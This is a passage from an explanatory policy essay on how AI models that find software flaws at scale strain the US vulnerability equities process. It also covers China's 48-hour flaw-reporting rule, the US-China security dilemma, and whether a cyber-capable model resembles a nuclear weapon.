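In May, 35 House members from both parties asked the National Cyber Director to prepare for such a surge, MeriTalk reported in *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. In September, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), two veterans of the subject, argued in *After the Flood* that the process itself has to change. Daniel oversaw it in the Obama White House.

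The simplest change would be to disclose every flaw automatically except the few that an agency fights to keep. Officials would then spend their time on perhaps fifty hard cases instead of five thousand easy ones. Healey told Zetter in early 2025 that he could easily imagine the Trump administration taking the opposite default and keeping flaws unless it had a reason to disclose them. That default would do much more damage with thousands of flaws than it would have done with forty.

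A capable model also opens a loophole, because the process covers only flaws that the government knows about. If the NSA can find a new way into a common router in an afternoon, it has less need to store one. It could put off the search until it needs access to the router, and until then it would have nothing to submit.

AI companies now make many of these decisions. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that Glasswing is one of the first attempts by a company to run its own equities process. Anthropic decides who hears of a flaw and when, but it has no intelligence staff who would want to keep the flaw for spying. Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, has a conflict of interest because the NSA helps run it. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that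 experts consider the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, though they think it could help owners decide what to patch first. Companies would probably share more with it if officials publicly promised that no agency would exploit the flaws companies submit.

### What would mass repair cost the United States?

Some people expect governments to lose a great deal of access as software flaws are fixed. The entrepreneur Steve Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*, predicts that companies will find and patch the flaws that intelligence agencies have used for years, so the agencies' sources will "go dark" and every service will rush to replace them. He also asserts that some of the flaws Mythos found were already nation-state exploits, but offers no evidence. The police could lose access too. They often hack a suspect's phone because they can't break its encryption, and the cryptographer Matthew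 Green argues that AI repair could shrink the supply of flaws they rely on (Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*).

Losing access to adversaries' computers can also weaken defence. Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* describes how the NSA broke into the computers of a Chinese hacking group it called Byzantine Candor and found the source code of the group's new tools and a list of its future targets, which included White House officials and defence contractors. Defenders who know the targets and tools in advance can block an attack that no patch would have stopped.

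Others think that the United States would gain more than it lost by fixing flaws, because its companies and public services are so exposed to foreign hackers. It may also need zero-days less than outsiders assume. In 2016 Rob Joyce, then the NSA's chief hacker, said that for large corporate networks "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day". He had an interest in playing down the NSA's stockpile, and Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, was sceptical of the agency's assurances. But Volt Typhoon and Russia's hackers also use the methods Joyce described. However, if zero-days matter little to American spies, removing them will not do much to stop foreign spies either. Zero-days matter more to both sides against well-guarded targets, such as a weapons laboratory or a minister's phone.

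A rough calculation shows how AI changes the choice between keeping a flaw and disclosing it. Suppose a flaw yields intelligence worth 10 units a year, and an adversary who got it would do 100 units of harm. Keeping it makes sense only while the adversary's chance of getting it is below 10% a year. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.76%, the NSA should keep it. If better AI models raise the chance to 20%, the expected harm is 20 units and the NSA should disclose it. Better models also lower the flaw's intelligence value, because the target's own defenders may find it sooner.

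NSA officials have long justified keeping some flaws secret by saying that "nobody but us" could exploit them, because doing so took rare skill or enormous computing power. AI-enabled hacking undermines this justification. If open-weight models match the best American ones within 4 to 7 months, a flaw that takes rare skill to exploit may require that skill for only a few months.

However, if software contains so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, keeping a flaw secret is fairly safe. Even then, the NSA would lose little by disclosing any one flaw, since its model would soon find another. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for software that Americans depend on heavily, such as Windows or Linux, and weakest for a Chinese office program that hardly anyone in the United States uses. The United States can repair flaws in the first kind and exploit flaws in the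 second, though this policy would do little to reassure Chinese officials.

### China's 48-hour rule

Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Without the ministry's agreement, people may not publish a flaw before there is a patch. The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. An Alibaba engineer reported Log4Shell to the volunteers who maintained Log4j, but the company's cloud business did not promptly tell the ministry, so the ministry suspended a partnership with that business for six months.

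| | US equities process | Chinese rules of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Those that US agencies find or obtain, with exceptions | Those that companies learn of in their own products |
| Who must be told | Other agencies on the board | The industry ministry, within 48 hours |
| Does the maker know? | Not if the board keeps the flaw, perhaps for years | Yes |
| Main advantage for spies | A few long-lasting secrets | Early notice of many flaws |

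There is good evidence that Chinese intelligence benefits from the rules. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how flaws reported to the industry ministry reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rules probably explained part of a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups. The rise is only circumstantial evidence, because the groups may simply have become better at finding zero-days.

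In an earlier and more direct case, a researcher at 360 won a hacking contest in China in November 2018 with an iPhone exploit. *MIT Technology Review* reported that Chinese intelligence used the exploit against Uyghurs, a persecuted Muslim minority, before Apple released a patch in January 2019.

As AI finds more flaws, the 48-hour rule becomes more valuable to spies. They can use a reported flaw until owners patch it, and software makers with a long queue of reports take longer to fix each one. The rule also appears to cover foreign companies that sell network products in China. If so, a company that finds a flaw with Mythos would have to tell the Chinese government within two days. In 2025 Microsoft stopped sending sample exploit code to early-warning partners in countries with such rules, after attacks on its SharePoint software raised suspicions of a leak.

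The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report a flaw to the authorities within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting it. This condition limits what a European spy service could gain from the reports. Still, while the law was in draft, security experts warned that any government list of unpatched flaws would attract thieves.

### How American defence looks from Beijing

A *security dilemma* arises when one side's defence looks to the other like preparation for attack. The other side arms itself in response, which seems to confirm the first side's fears, and both end up less safe. Hacking is especially prone to this because the victims of a break-in may not be able to tell its purpose. The NSA's break-in at Byzantine Candor, for example, would have looked the same to its victims whether the agency wanted to block attacks or launch one.

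On 13 September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much easier to find flaws and write malware. He called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure (Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, he did not mention China's own hacking.

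In June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and complained that American organisations could use it to scan China's systems while the Chinese could not get "a glimpse" of it. He argued that China needed its own version to deter the United States, as nuclear states deter each other (Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*).

Both men have other motives. Zhou sells security products and announced a rival tool that month. Chen runs a spy service, and he listed threats to the party's political control ahead of threats to computers. But a Chinese official without such motives could reach the same conclusion from public reports. An American company holds a list of nearly 4,500 flaws that it has reported to open-source projects and that, as far as it knows, are still unpatched. Chinese banks and utilities run much of the same code. Some of the company's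 engineers reportedly work inside the NSA. According to MeriTalk, Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, called the new models "revolutionary warfare" in May. ChinaTalk quotes Buchanan as saying that a state with such a model would probably want to use it quietly, for spying or pre-positioning.

The security dilemma explains only part of the rivalry. In a pure security dilemma, both sides want only safety and would relax if they trusted each other. Volt Typhoon had begun breaking into American utilities by 2021, years before Mythos, so Glasswing cannot have provoked it. If China wants to be able to disrupt American forces in a war over Taiwan, reassurance about AI models will not make it give up that access.

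### Is a cyber-capable model like a nuclear weapon?

Krishnan, an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve, accepts that no zero-day has killed on the scale of a nuclear bomb. He argues that Mythos is comparable because it is a sudden leap in power that its makers may be unable to control, and because it gives nearly anyone a power to coerce others that once belonged to strong states. The comparison is useful on the question of control because AI developers, like the physicists of the 1940s, understand the technology best but cannot decide what governments will do with it.

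The prediction about coercion looks weaker after eight months. Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since August, but the AI-assisted attacks British officials have seen since then relied on familiar weaknesses.

The comparison is most misleading about deterrence. A state can display a missile without making it less dangerous, but if it displays an exploit, the other side can patch the flaw. Buchanan therefore expects a government that wants to attack to keep its abilities secret. A state can still advertise that it has a strong model, as Zhou wants China to do, but its rivals have to guess what the model could break on a given day.

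A model that finds a software flaw can also help repair it, whereas a warhead can't make a city bombproof. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until 1949, while the lead in AI lasts months. And because anyone can copy a model's files, inspectors could not count models as they count missile silos. A leader who takes the comparison with nuclear weapons literally may spend money on an ineffective deterrent instead of using the same model to repair the country's software.

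### What could ease the rivalry

The most practical step is to repair shared open-source code for everyone. Chinese systems get the same Linux patches as American ones, so the repairs make both countries safer and are hard to mistake for an attack. Anthropic could show more convincingly that the repairs are meant for everyone by reporting flaws to Chinese maintainers of widely used projects on the same terms as to others.

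But Beijing would still know that Americans see each flaw first, and that spies could use it in the months before it is patched. Chinese maintainers might also have to report flaws to their government within 48 hours, in which case warning them would give the Ministry of State Security flaws it could exploit. Shared repairs also do nothing for software that only China uses, and American agencies have little reason to disclose flaws in it.

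The US government could also publish more about the flaws it keeps, including how many there are, how long it has held them, how many were kept without review, and how often the agencies that attack outvoted those that defend. These figures would not identify any particular flaw. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that the public knows nothing about those votes. Britain offers a partial model for outside checks. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, published an outline of its own equities process in 2018, and an independent surveillance commissioner reviews how that process works.

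China would have little reason to believe the American numbers, because an outsider can't verify a secret stockpile. China has also shown no sign of publishing its own. If Washington disclosed more flaws in the hope that Beijing would follow, it might just lose access to the systems it targets. The better reason to publish the numbers is that Americans bear the risk when their government leaves a flaw open. Congress has already required unclassified figures for every year since 2018, but by early 2025 the intelligence agencies had released them for only one.
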